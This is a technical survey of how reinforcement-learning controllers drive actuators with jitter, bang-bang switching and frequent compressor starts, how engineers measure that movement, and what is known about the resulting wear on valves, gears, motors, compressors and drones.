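# Jittery and wear-inducing actuation in reinforcement-learning controllers

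## How a learned controller drives an actuator, and how movement wears it

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries out commands, usually on a simulated machine, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts the controller until the scores stop improving. Engineers have used the method on walking robots, heat pumps, cooling plants and industrial valves. The resulting controllers often score well but still strain the equipment by driving a motor or valve from one extreme to the other, making it tremble, or stopping and starting it far more often than the task needs. This happens without any tampering, and the equipment accepts every command, but it may wear out early.

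Suppose that on a mild day a house needs half the heat its heat pump can deliver, and that the compressor, the heat pump's motor-driven pump, can only be on or off. A controller that runs the compressor for an hour and rests it for an hour starts it 12 times a day. A controller that alternates every five minutes delivers the same heat with 144 starts. The heat passes through a concrete floor that takes hours to warm, so the room stays near 21 °C either way. Each of the 132 extra starts shortens the compressor's life slightly without making the house more comfortable.

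In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) had to choose how often their controller for an occupied house in Madrid would send commands. In pilot simulations, they tried up to twelve commands an hour and found no substantial gain. They settled on two an hour as a precaution, because frequent commands might multiply compressor starts, though they did not count the starts.

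### The control loop and the learned policy

A controller works in a loop. A sensor measures something, the controller turns the measurement into a command, an actuator carries out the command, and the plant (the engineers' word for whatever the controller regulates) responds, which changes the next measurement. In the Madrid house, which is the plant, the sensors measure room temperature, humidity and sunshine, among other things. The actuators are the heat pump and the valve on each heating circuit, and the commands set the temperature of the water leaving the pump and how far each valve opens.

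An actuator's movement can differ from the policy's command. The Madrid valves take one to two minutes to open or close after the command arrives. The policy outputs a fraction for each valve, but in practice the valve is either fully open or fully shut.

Most industrial loops use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Siraskar (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, puts its share above 95% of industrial controllers, citing a survey from 2002. A PID controller computes its command $u$ from the tracking error $e$, the gap between the desired and the measured value:

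$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\, ds + K_d \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An engineer tunes the three constants.

In reinforcement learning the engineer writes a reward instead, and training finds the controller. That controller is the policy: a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to the command it sends. After each command the policy's surroundings, which in Siraskar's account include the valve, the process and the sensors, return a reward $r$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all later rewards:

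$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later.

Training takes so many trials that developers mostly run it in simulation. The Madrid team trained their policy on 200 simulated heating seasons, more than a million half-hourly decisions, and then installed it in the house without further learning. In their simulation, the valves moved instantly. Simulated valves never wear unless the model includes wear. Some teams learn from real equipment instead. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no accurate simulator for the two cooling plants they controlled, so they trained on the plants' records and retrained every day.

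PPO and SAC are two widely used training algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects new experience with the current policy, makes commands that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience and adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its commands during training.

### Bang-bang control, jitter and cycling

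Bang-bang control uses only the extreme values of a command, however often it switches between them. A cart that accelerates at full force for the first half of its journey and brakes at full force for the second half is under bang-bang control, even though its command switches only once.

Jitter means rapid changes of command that do not serve the task. If a valve should stay half open but receives commands of 49%, 51%, 49% and 51% in successive seconds, its command is jittery, even though it never comes near either end of its range. What counts as rapid depends on the plant. For a humanoid robot, *Athena-WBC* (2026) places jitter between 8 and 25 oscillations a second. In a house with underfloor heating, a change every five minutes is faster than the floor can respond.

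Cycling is the repeated stopping and starting of equipment, counted in starts per day. The compressor with 144 starts is cycling, and because it has no settings between off and full power, it is also under bang-bang control. A variable-speed compressor can cycle without bang-bang control, by dropping to zero and returning to 40% power many times a day. It can also vary its power without cycling. In a heat-pump simulation in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026), one policy moved its command more than the standard controller did but never restarted the compressor.

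### How movement turns into wear

A control valve opens and closes by sliding a stem through packing, a tight ring of soft material that stops the fluid from leaking out. As a first approximation, engineers estimate wear on sliding surfaces with Archard's law, which says that the volume of material lost grows with the contact force multiplied by the distance slid. Packing wear therefore depends on how far the stem travels in total, so a thousand tiny strokes wear the packing as much as a few long ones of the same total length.

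A small change of command may not move the stem at all, though. Static friction between stem and packing, known as stiction, holds it in place. Damarla (2026), in *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)*, describes the sequence: the command changes while the stem stays put, then the stem breaks loose and jumps, then it keeps moving until the command changes direction. Siraskar uses a simple model of this. Let $u_k$ be the command at step $k$, $x_k$ the valve's position, and $e_k = u_k - x_{k-1}$ the distance the valve still has to go. Then

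$$x_k = \begin{cases} x_{k-1} & \text{if } |e_k| \le f_S \\ x_{k-1} + e_k - \mathrm{sign}(e_k)\, f_D & \text{if } |e_k| > f_S \end{cases}$$

where $f_S$ stands for static friction and $f_D$ for friction in motion. Take $f_S = 5$ and $f_D = 2$, in percent of full travel, with the valve at 50. A command that jitters between 48 and 52 leaves the stem exactly where it is. A command that jitters between 44 and 56 throws it back and forth between 46 and 54 at every step. Tripling the jitter has taken the stem from no travel to 8% of its range per step.

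Stiction can also cause oscillation under an ordinary PID controller. While the valve sticks, the error persists and the integral term builds up until the valve jumps too far. The same thing then happens in the other direction. Damarla lists faster valve wear among the consequences but does not measure it.

Reversal is the harmful movement in gears. Meshing teeth need a small gap between them, called backlash, to turn freely. As long as the torque points one way, the same tooth faces stay pressed together. When it reverses, the driving tooth crosses the gap and strikes the opposite face. Jitter around zero torque therefore causes a knock at every change of sign, while the same jitter on top of a heavy steady load may cause none. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) attributes the wear from high-frequency commands to mechanical impacts of this general sort.

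Wear tends to accelerate, since a wider gap lets the tooth gather more speed before it hits. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) models an aged robot joint as having worn teeth, which increase backlash, and degraded lubrication, which raises friction. In the wheel-legged humanoid described in *X2-N* (2026), backlash in the ankle's roll joint grew from about 5 to about 50 arcminutes. At the end of a 30-centimetre link, 50 arcminutes would mean about 4 millimetres of play. The paper attributes the increase to prolonged operation in general, so it is evidence that gears wear, but not that jitter caused the wear.

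Gears can also fail under a single heavy load. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) reports on a one-legged robot that learned to do a front flip. On the second trial, the central gear in its ankle broke on landing. The load came from the impact with the ground, which a smooth command alone would not have prevented. A second policy, trained to limit the load on the transmission, completed eight trials without a failure.

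Heat ages the insulation on a motor's windings. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in the windings is proportional to the current squared. At a steady 10 amperes, the mean square is 100. If the current instead alternates between 5 and 15 amperes, the average current and torque are unchanged, but the mean square rises to 125, so the windings produce a quarter more heat. Larger swings around the same average current produce more heat, even if the motor never reverses.

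*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mean squared torque as a proxy for this heating and logs it alongside motor temperature. The learned policy suppressed heating even though its total mean squared torque across all joints was about 1.2 times that of the manufacturer's controller. Evidently, the distribution of load across the joints matters as well as the total. This comparison concerns load in general, so the case against rapidly changing current rests for now on the physics.

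Starting a compressor puts a short, intense load on its motor. Copeland's bulletin *ZP16 to ZP44K3E and ZP14 to ZP61K5E R-410A* (2024) gives a starting current of six or more times the running current, lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds, for one family of scroll compressors. At six times the current, the windings heat 36 times as fast. Frequent starts can also wear the starter. According to Trane's *Compressor Starts per Hour RTAC*, the RTAC chiller's built-in timer permits 10 or 11 starts an hour in practice, but starter components may wear excessively at that rate. The recommended limit for another type of starter is four an hour, because its resistors need time to cool.

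Lubrication is the larger concern. A compressor's shaft rides on a film of oil, and the shaft's rotation builds up the pressure that keeps the film in place, so this pressure is absent at rest. Link and Deschamps (2010), in *Prediction of Bearing Loads During the Startup of Reciprocating Compressors*, simulated the first turns of a refrigeration piston compressor and checked the simulated piston position and cylinder pressure against measurements. Friction losses in the bearings were by far the greatest in the first cycle, a sign that metal was touching metal. After six cycles the compressor had almost reached full speed. *Investigation of Start Up Process in Oil Flooded Twin Screw Compressors* describes a similar lack of lubrication in screw compressors and predicts rapid wear where they start and stop often. This wear occurs at each start, so it depends on the number of starts and hardly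 at all on how the command changes between them.

Starting also drives oil out of the compressor. According to the trade paper ACHR News, the pressure in the crankcase drops at each start, the mixture of oil and refrigerant foams, and the compressor often pumps much of its oil into the pipes. The oil returns only while the compressor is running, so Copeland treats the minimum running time as the most critical limit. It says that shorter runs, "for instance to maintain very tight temperature control", lead to progressive oil loss and damage. The time needed to return the oil depends on the system, and Copeland tells installers to determine it by testing. In the house described earlier, hour-long runs would probably return the oil, but five-minute runs might not.

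### What an ordinary reward leaves out

Manjavacas and colleagues built the reward for the Madrid house from two charges, one for discomfort and one for energy:

$$r_t = -\Big[(1-w)\, b\, D_t + w\, a\, P_t \,/ \sqrt{1 + D_t}\,\Big]$$

Here $D_t$ is how many degrees, on average, the rooms are outside their comfort bands, and $P_t$ is the heat pump's electrical power. The weight $w$ on energy was 0.75 for this house, and the constants $a$ and $b$ bring the two penalties to a similar scale. The square root lowers the energy penalty while the rooms are uncomfortable. The formula does not include the previous command. Under a reward of this form, two policies that produce the same temperatures and the same power use receive the same return, whether they start the compressor 12 times a day or 144.

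Rewards usually follow this pattern, with tracking error in place of discomfort on a robot or a valve. Luo and colleagues based the reward for their cooling plants on energy consumption alone, and relied on a separate rule to stop chillers from switching more than once every two hours. More generally, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) say in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that standard formulations add up rewards without regard to how the commands change from one step to the next.

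The energy term does penalize frequent starts and jitter a little, because starts draw extra power and jitter heats motors, provided the simulator models those losses. It does not include the price of a new compressor. Even simulating compressor breakdowns would make little difference, because of the discount factor. In their heat-pump simulation, Ahmed and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$, an ordinary choice, with a command every 15 minutes. At that rate, a loss one week away carries about a thousandth of the weight of a loss now, and the loss from a compressor failing five years early carries practically none.

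Some designers penalize movement in the reward. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) includes a soft penalty on frequent chiller switching. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) penalizes the difference between successive commands, citing wear on valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment.

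## Measuring movement, and why a smooth signal can still wear a machine

To penalize movement, or to compare how much two controllers cause, engineers have to reduce a long record of commands to a number. They use several formulas, which can rank the same controllers in opposite orders.

Suppose a valve receives a command every five minutes, 288 times a day. Signal A opens it fully, leaves it open for half the day and closes it again. Signal B switches it between 49% and 51% open at every step. Signal C moves it through a full stroke every hour, opening it one hour and closing it the next.

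### Measures of movement

Total variation is the sum of the absolute changes. If $u_k$ is the command at step $k$, then

$$TV = \sum_k |u_{k+1} - u_k|$$

*Optimal control of the double integrator with minimum total variation* (2019) describes this as the total distance a signal moves up and down, so a sine wave that climbs from 0 to 1 and then falls to −1 has a total variation of 3. If a full stroke counts as 100 points, A scores 200, B 576 and C 2,400. Some papers divide the total by the number of steps. Calculating the same sum from the valve's actual position, instead of its command, gives the valve's travel. Wind-turbine engineers calculate travel for blade angle, as in *LIDAR-Assisted Exact Output Regulation for Load Mitigation in Wind Turbines* (2019).

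Mean squared change averages the squares of the changes over $N$ steps:

$$MSC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (u_{k+1} - u_k)^2$$

Squaring makes one large change outweigh many small ones. If a full stroke counts as 1, A makes two changes of 1 in 288 steps, which gives about 0.007. B gives 0.0004 and C gives 0.083. B travels nearly three times as far as A but scores 17 times better on this measure. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared difference of this kind to train smoother policies. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* instead tries $\log(1 + |u_{k+1} - u_k|)$, which penalizes occasional large adjustments less.

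Jerk is the third derivative of position. Force is proportional to acceleration, so jerk reflects how quickly the applied force changes, and *SmoothVLA* (2026) uses it as the main measure of smoothness for a robot arm. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) computes it from commands sent 50 times a second, as the mean size of

$$\frac{u_{k+3} - 3u_{k+2} + 3u_{k+1} - u_k}{\Delta t^3}$$

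where $\Delta t$ is the time between commands. This is only jerk if the command is a position. If the command is a motor torque, the first difference already measures the change in force.

*SMILE* (2026), which presents a method for smoothing robot-arm motion, measures reversals, or changes of direction, as the share of adjacent velocity steps that change sign. The method reduced this share by 42%. It reduced peak acceleration by 79% within each batch of planned movements but by only 19% over the whole motion, so the size of an improvement also depends on the measure.

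Starts per day is the number of times a signal changes from off to on each day. If the three signals drove a variable-speed compressor, A would start it once a day, C would start it twelve times, and B would keep it running continuously.

### The smoothness score

Much of the reinforcement-learning literature uses a score from Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers often look for peaks in a signal's frequency spectrum, but Mysore and colleagues found that neural-network controllers sometimes spread their movement over many frequencies without a clear peak. They therefore average over the whole spectrum:

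$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

A Fourier transform splits the command into $n$ sine waves. $M_i$ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency $f_i$, and $f_s$ is the number of commands per unit of time. Large, high-frequency waves raise the score, so a lower score means a smoother command.

| Over one day | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (points) | 200 | 576 | 2,400 |
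| Mean squared change (full stroke = 1) | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.083 |
| Jerk (full strokes per step cubed) | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Reversals | 1 | 287 | 23 |
| Starts, for a compressor | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Smoothness score | 0.0026 | 0.00007 | 0.0026 |

A and C have the same smoothness score, even though C moves twelve times as far. C repeats exactly every two hours, which concentrates its movement in six frequencies. A's movement spreads over 72 frequencies, each contributing about a twelfth as much as each of C's, so the average comes out the same.

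Mysore and colleagues warn that comparing scores between different problems is not necessarily meaningful. The formula shows why. For a steady tremor of amplitude $M$ and frequency $f$, recorded for a time $T$, it reduces to

$$Sm = \frac{4 M f}{f_s^2\, T}$$

Doubling the command rate divides the score by four even though the motor trembles exactly as before, and doubling the recording length halves the score. The amplitude also depends on the command's units, and some tasks need more rapid movement than others. Scores of 0.001 on a drone and 0.005 on a simulated pendulum therefore don't show which controller is jitterier.

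A low score can also be a sign of failure, since a valve that never moves gets a perfect score on every measure in the table. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that smoothness measures mislead when a failed policy barely moves.

### From movement to damage

As a formula, Archard's law for sliding wear is

$$V = K\,\frac{F L}{H}$$

where $V$ is the volume lost, $F$ the contact force, $L$ the distance slid, $H$ the hardness of the softer surface, and $K$ a constant that engineers find by experiment. In a valve whose packing presses on the stem with a steady force, only $L$ depends on the controller. If the stem follows the command exactly, C wears the packing twelve times as fast as A and about four times as fast as B.

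The law does not depend on how abruptly the stem moves. Suppose an engineer smooths signal C so that the valve moves a twelfth of a stroke every five minutes, opening over one hour and closing over the next. The signal's mean squared change falls from 0.083 to 0.007, the same as A's, and its jerk also falls to A's level. But the stem still travels 2,400 points a day, so the packing wears as fast as before.

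In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020) simulated a motor shaft using a model based on Archard's law, which adds wear in proportion to the shaft's speed. At a constant 10 volts, a command with no variation, jerk or reversals, the shaft reached its wear limit after 3.4 seconds (they chose the constants to suit a short simulation). A learned controller penalized for missing a target life of 9 seconds made the shaft last about that long.

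Metal parts also fail by fatigue, when repeated loads slowly grow a crack. To estimate fatigue, engineers first break an irregular load history into cycles of different sizes, usually with a procedure called rainflow counting. They then apply Miner's rule:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of cycles of size $S_i$ that the part has been through, and $N_i$ is the number of such cycles that would break it. Failure is likely when $D$ reaches about 1. For many metals, $N_i$ is proportional to $S_i^{-m}$, where the exponent $m$ depends on the material and the shape of the part.

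Suppose $m = 3$, a common value for welded steel, and the load on some part of the valve is proportional to the valve's movement. A causes one full-size cycle a day and C causes twelve. B causes 144 cycles, but each is a fiftieth of the size and does $50^3 = 125{,}000$ times less damage, so B does about a thousandth of A's damage in total. Some steels, unlike aluminium, also have a fatigue limit, a load below which they can endure cycles indefinitely. In a part made of such a steel, B might do no damage.

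The exponent can guide the choice of measure. With $m = 0$, cycles of all sizes count equally, and B is the worst of the three signals. With $m = 1$, the sum is proportional to travel, and C is the worst, with B in between. From $m = 3$ upwards, only large movements matter much.

A compressor belongs near $m = 0$ because each start wears it, so the natural measure is starts per day, together with the length of each run. The same goes for solenoid valves, which an electromagnet snaps open or shut. *PreMa* (2022) compares predicting a solenoid valve's remaining life to predicting a heart's remaining beats. In one of its tests, a valve still worked normally after operating every two seconds for two days, about 75,000 cycles. At C's twelve cycles a day, a valve would take 17 years to reach that number.

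For valve packing, $m = 1$ and the right measure is stem travel. For gears, it is the number of torque reversals, weighted by how hard the teeth strike. For motor windings, it is the mean squared current, which can be high even when the current is perfectly steady. For wind turbines, *Fault-Tolerant Individual Pitch Control of Floating Offshore Wind Turbines* (2020) recommends the actuator duty cycle, a widely used criterion for the lifespan of the actuators that set the pitch of the blades. Engineers commonly define it as the actuator's average speed divided by its maximum speed, so it is another measure of travel.

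### When the valve does not follow the command

These estimates assume that the stem follows the command. Many valves have a deadband, which Power Magazine describes as a dead zone that the command must cross after changing direction before the valve responds. With a deadband of half a point, each of B's 2-point steps would move the stem 1.5 points, reducing daily travel from 576 points to 432. With a deadband of 2 points or more, the stem would not move at all, so B would cause no packing wear despite the 287 reversals in its command. A 2-point deadband would shorten each of C's 100-point strokes by only 2 points.

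But the deadband makes control worse. After each reversal, a PID controller's integral term has to ramp the command across the band before the valve starts to move, according to the trade site instrumentation.co.za. Repairing the valve would improve control, but it could also turn B's harmless jitter into 576 points of real travel a day.

Plants rarely measure a valve's actual position, as Damarla notes, so operators often cannot tell whether the stem is moving. They can get some idea by switching the controller to manual, changing its output by half a percent at a time and watching whether the process responds. Power Magazine recommends this as a test for stiction.

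The gap between command and movement also exists in machines without a deadband. *Adaptive sliding mode formation control for space interferometer missions* (2026) compares controllers that keep a group of spacecraft in formation. The command from one rapidly switching controller had about 12,000 times the total variation of the command from a smoothed version. The total variation of the position error was only about 22 times as large, presumably because the spacecraft were too heavy to follow the switching.

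Robotics papers differ in whether they measure the commands sent to the robot or its resulting motion. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) follows earlier work in scoring the commands instead of the motion. *Smooth Action Chunking* warns that the smoothness of a command "need not survive execution", and also reports vibration calculated from recorded joint speeds. The recorded motion is probably the better guide to mechanical wear, though it contains sensor noise that the command does not.

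### Tests against measured wear

The assumption that rapid commands wear actuators predates the use of reinforcement learning in control. Garpinger (2009), in *Design of Robust PID Controllers with Constrained Control Signal Activity*, states his assumption that high amplitude and frequency are the main causes of actuator wear. His method limits how much sensor noise increases the variance of the command. Larsson and Hägglund, in *Control Signal Constraints and Filter Order Selection for PI and PID Controllers*, say more cautiously that large differences between successive commands "may harm actuators".

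Experiments on learned controllers have come closer to measuring wear by recording electric current. On a real drone, Mysore and colleagues compared a PID controller with several learned ones. Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller, had about eleven times the PID controller's smoothness score and drew 22.9 amperes, compared with 8.1 for the PID controller. Another learned policy had nearly three times the PID controller's score but drew slightly less current than the PID controller. A third had about the same score as the PID controller and drew only 4.6 amperes, although it followed the pilot's commands much less accurately. The controller with the highest score drew the most current, but the score was a poor guide to current among the others. Mysore and colleagues also state that motor wear fell significantly, but they report no measurement of it.

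In *Dynamic Input Mapping Inversion to Eliminate Algebraic Loops in Hydraulic Actuator Control* (2024), a new controller cut the energy in a hydraulic valve's unwanted fluctuations to less than 60% of its previous level. The paper describes this as a significant reduction in wear, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure wear.

In the trade magazine Control Global, practising engineers answering a question about an oscillating valve agreed that the oscillation would wear the valve's packing faster, but said this is usually not a problem.

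Few studies have compared movement with measured wear, and none of them appears to involve a learned controller. Materials scientists have made the comparison for simple contacts. *Microstructure Evolution and Fretting Wear Mechanisms of Steels Undergoing Oscillatory Sliding Contact* reports preliminary tests in which steel pins rubbed against steel discs in tiny strokes, and the wear rate rose in proportion to the length of the stroke. Archard's law predicts this, because doubling the stroke at a fixed frequency doubles the sliding distance. But the proportionality may not hold for the smallest movements. According to *The Effect of Disc Surface Topography on the Dry Gross Fretting Wear*, slip over only part of the contact causes cracks, while slip over the whole contact removes material.

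*Wear in wind turbine pitch bearings* reports the tests closest to a working actuator, on 750-millimetre bearings of the kind that let turbine blades change angle. After 1,250 small oscillations, 13% of the exposed contact areas had severe wear and 55% had no wear. After 12,500, more than 90% had severe wear. A controller that adjusts the blades once per rotor turn, roughly every six seconds, would reach 12,500 oscillations in about a day.

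These results support counting cycles, but the size of the movement also matters in a way that none of the formulas above captures. In *Exploring limiting factors of wear in pitch bearings of wind turbines*, Behnke and Schleich (2023) tested full-size bearings to find out which loads, speeds and amplitudes cause wear. Small oscillations push grease out of the contact, and medium-sized ones seem to do more harm than the very smallest, while larger movements bring the grease back. In tests on small bearings and on blade bearings about 5 metres across, interrupting the small oscillations with occasional large movements effectively prevented wear. Extra travel can therefore reduce wear in such a bearing, and a controller penalized for every degree of travel might cut out the large movements that protect it.

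## What has been observed on robots, in buildings and on valves

Several teams have described how learned controllers drive real or simulated equipment, with the most detailed evidence for a racing drone and much less for valves and buildings.

### A drone that overheated its motors

Researchers at Boston University built the flight-control software Neuroflight around a policy they trained in simulation with PPO. The pilot asks for a rate of rotation about each of the drone's three axes, and the policy sends each of the four motors a command between 0 and 1. Training produced dozens of policies, and the developers had to run basic flight tests to find any that worked. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), who obtained one of these policies and flew it themselves, report in *How to Train your Quadrotor* that it was the only one that proved controllable on the real drone.

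Neuroflight's motor commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 hertz. A successor policy on the same drone sent about 730 commands a second, and at that rate a command that alternated between rising and falling at every step would oscillate at 365 hertz. If Neuroflight ran at a similar rate, its commands were alternating at almost every step. The motors overheated, and the team had to limit testing to avoid destroying them.

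The drone still followed the pilot's commands well, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second, compared with 5.01 for a tuned PID controller. A propeller cannot change speed hundreds of times a second, so most of the oscillation presumably produced heat instead of motion. If the current in the windings rose by the nearly threefold factor noted earlier, they produced about eight times as much heat as under the PID controller, because heat increases with the square of the current. These figures come from one policy, the best of its batch, so they don't show how much the current would vary between training runs.

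Neuroflight's developers had already tried to prevent this. Their reward had five parts, including a movement penalty and a bonus for using little throttle while the tracking error was small:

$$-100\,\max_i \left|y_t^{(i)} - y_{t-1}^{(i)}\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1000\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i y_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $y_t^{(i)}$ is the command to motor $i$ at step $t$. At 34% throttle, roughly what the drone needs to hover, the bonus is 660 points a step. Swinging a motor's command by half its range at every step subtracts 50 points. A policy could therefore change its commands sharply at every step and still keep more than 90% of the bonus. The policy's inputs were only the tracking error and its latest change, so they did not include the previous command, which the penalty used to measure movement.

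Neuroflight's commands were probably already rough in simulation, where there were no physical motors to overheat. In their paper on smoothness regularisation, Mysore and colleagues give Neuroflight a smoothness score of 0.00323 in simulation, compared with 0.00029 for a PID controller (higher is rougher). The ratio of 11 to 1 is about the same as in real flight. *How to Train your Quadrotor*, from the same group, nevertheless describes Neuroflight as smooth in simulation and rough only on the real drone.

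The oscillation was not necessary for flying. The group redesigned the reward and gave the policy its previous command as an input. All the controllers trained this way flew, with a weaker peak at about 130 hertz and an average current of 5.9 amperes. These policies still sent noisier commands in the air than in simulation, and in preliminary tests, longer training in simulation seemed to make the real commands even noisier.

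### Other drones, arms and legged robots

Reports on other drones contain less about the motors. Mysore and colleagues describe an earlier project by Molchanov and others in which some policies flew the drone stably, while others visibly shook it or could not get it off the ground. Molchanov's team measured oscillations of the drone's frame but did not report how the motor commands behaved.

*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a policy running on PX4, an open-source autopilot. The real drone's position and velocity largely matched the simulation, but its motor commands differed more. The paper attributes the difference to inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond. This suggests that a simulator can predict a drone's path well but still predict poorly how much work its motors will do.

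On standard simulated tasks, a policy can earn a high return and still give jittery commands. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 policies with each of several algorithms, without any smoothing, and compared the averages. DDPG and TD3 train a policy that gives one command for each observation, whereas SAC's policy chooses among commands at random during training. On a spacecraft-landing task, TD3 scored 271 points and SAC 278, but TD3's smoothness score, on which higher means rougher, was more than four times as high. On a pendulum task, DDPG and SAC earned similar returns, but DDPG's smoothness score was five times as high.

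*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) compares ordinary PPO policies with policies trained using its smoothing method, ASAP, on robot arms and legs in Isaac-Lab, a detailed robot simulator. The comparison helps separate jitter from movement the task needs, because if a smoother policy does the task equally well, the extra movement was unnecessary.

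When a Franka robot arm lifted a cube, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell by 60%, while the return fell by less than 2%. When the arm only had to reach for a target, the score fell by 31%, and the average distance between hand and target shrank from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When a four-legged ANYmal robot walked over rough ground, the score fell by 18% and the return by about 4%. By this test, much of the arm's movement was jitter. Less of the legged robot's movement may have been superfluous, because walking needs rapid changes of command. All of these robots were simulated, so the experiments could not show any effect on gears or motors.

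The broken ankle gear and the loosened joint described earlier do not fill this gap, since nobody traced either to jitter.

### Valves

Siraskar compared a policy with a PID controller on a simulated valve, and concluded that the policy tracked its target better but the valve would last longer under the PID controller. The valve followed the stiction model given earlier, with $f_S = 8.40$ for static friction and $f_D = 3.524$ for friction in motion. The valve fed a process with a gain of 3.8, a delay of 2.5 seconds and a time constant of 156 seconds. Siraskar trained the policy with DDPG for 39 hours, starting with a tenth of the friction and raising it in stages.

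The reward was roughly the reciprocal of the tracking error, with a fixed penalty for leaving the permitted flow range. Reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 thus multiplied the reward by about ten, and there was no penalty for moving the valve.

In the main test, both controllers had to bring the flow to 100 units and hold it there. The PID controller overshot widely and took about 700 seconds to settle. The policy settled in about 220 seconds with hardly any overshoot, but small ripples remained in the flow. Siraskar infers from such ripples that the valve would wear faster, but does not calculate wear or stem travel.

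With the model's friction values, the stem moves at least $f_S - f_D$, or about 4.9 units, each time it jumps. The flow in this process settles smoothly when the valve stays still, so a lasting ripple requires the stem to jump back and forth, travelling at least 9.8 units per ripple. Holding a flow of 100 takes a valve position of only about 26, so three ripples move the stem farther than opening the valve to that position does.

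The ripples look small because the process responds slowly. A jump of 4.9 units initially changes the flow by about 0.12 units a second, so a stem that is in the wrong position for a few seconds barely changes the graph of the flow. Siraskar's concern about wear is therefore well founded, and the graphs may understate the problem. But the PID controller also had to move the stem in jumps, and its large overshoot added to the stem's travel. Adding up the stem's movements in the simulation would have shown which controller moved it more.

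Other features of the experiment weaken the comparison. The PID controller had a filter that suppressed its response to rapid noise, while Siraskar deliberately left the policy unfiltered to see its natural behaviour. Siraskar also attributes the PID controller's advantage to its better rejection of disturbances, but the tests were mixed:

- When noise entered with the target signal, the policy followed it and the PID controller barely reacted.
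- When noise entered between the controller and the valve, the PID controller suffered and the policy did not.
- Noise in the measured flow affected both about equally, as did a simulated vibration from passing trains.

Siraskar then varied the delay and the friction. The ripples vanished when both were reduced to a hundredth of their normal values, and the delay was the main cause. Siraskar concludes that reinforcement learning did not introduce the ripples. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the PID controller faced the same delay and produced a smoother flow. The ripples seem to have come from this policy combined with the delay.

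Siraskar also examined three earlier studies of learned valve control and found disturbances in the controlled signal in all of them. In one, on the hot-water supply of a heating system, the policy responded faster and with smaller errors than two conventional controllers, but its response was much noisier.

Experiments on real valves show that conventional control can be rougher than reinforcement learning. *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning* (Daoudi, Mavkov and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on three throttle valves of the kind that regulate the air supply to car engines. The conventional controller was a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term. Friction caused its integral term to build up, as described earlier, and this made the valve plate overshoot and oscillate around its target.

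Adding a learned correction to the PI controller's command reduced the tracking error in every test. Daoudi and colleagues say they did not try to design the best possible PI controller, so the result does not show that learning beats good conventional tuning. They scored the controllers by tracking error, and the training cost function did not penalize movement, so it is unclear whether the better tracking came with more or less movement.

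### Heat pumps in houses

In heated buildings, the main concern is how often the compressor starts, but published comparisons seldom count starts. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. One used model predictive control (MPC), which plans the next 24 hours with a model of the building, carries out the first step and then plans again. The other used reinforcement learning. It also planned with a model, but learned the model's parameters and its own priorities from data.

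MPC ran in February and March 2023, and the learned controller from late January to late February 2025. Each yielded 23 usable days. Compared with the house's existing controls, the learned controller saved about 22% of the heating energy and MPC about 20%. Part of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the savings were about 7% for the learned controller and 13% for MPC.

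Mulayim and colleagues do not report compressor starts, which neither controller determined directly. Each controller set the thermostat once an hour, to the nearest half degree, and the thermostat ran the heat pump by its own rules. The thermostat had a separate temperature sensor and often stopped the heating earlier than the learned controller had planned. A count of starts would therefore have reflected the thermostat's behaviour as well as the learned controller's.

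The closest thing to switching data is a record of backup heater use on one cold day for each controller. The existing controls turned the heater on three times, MPC turned it on once, and the learned controller used it only at 9 in the morning. This favours the advanced controllers, but little can be inferred from it about the compressor.

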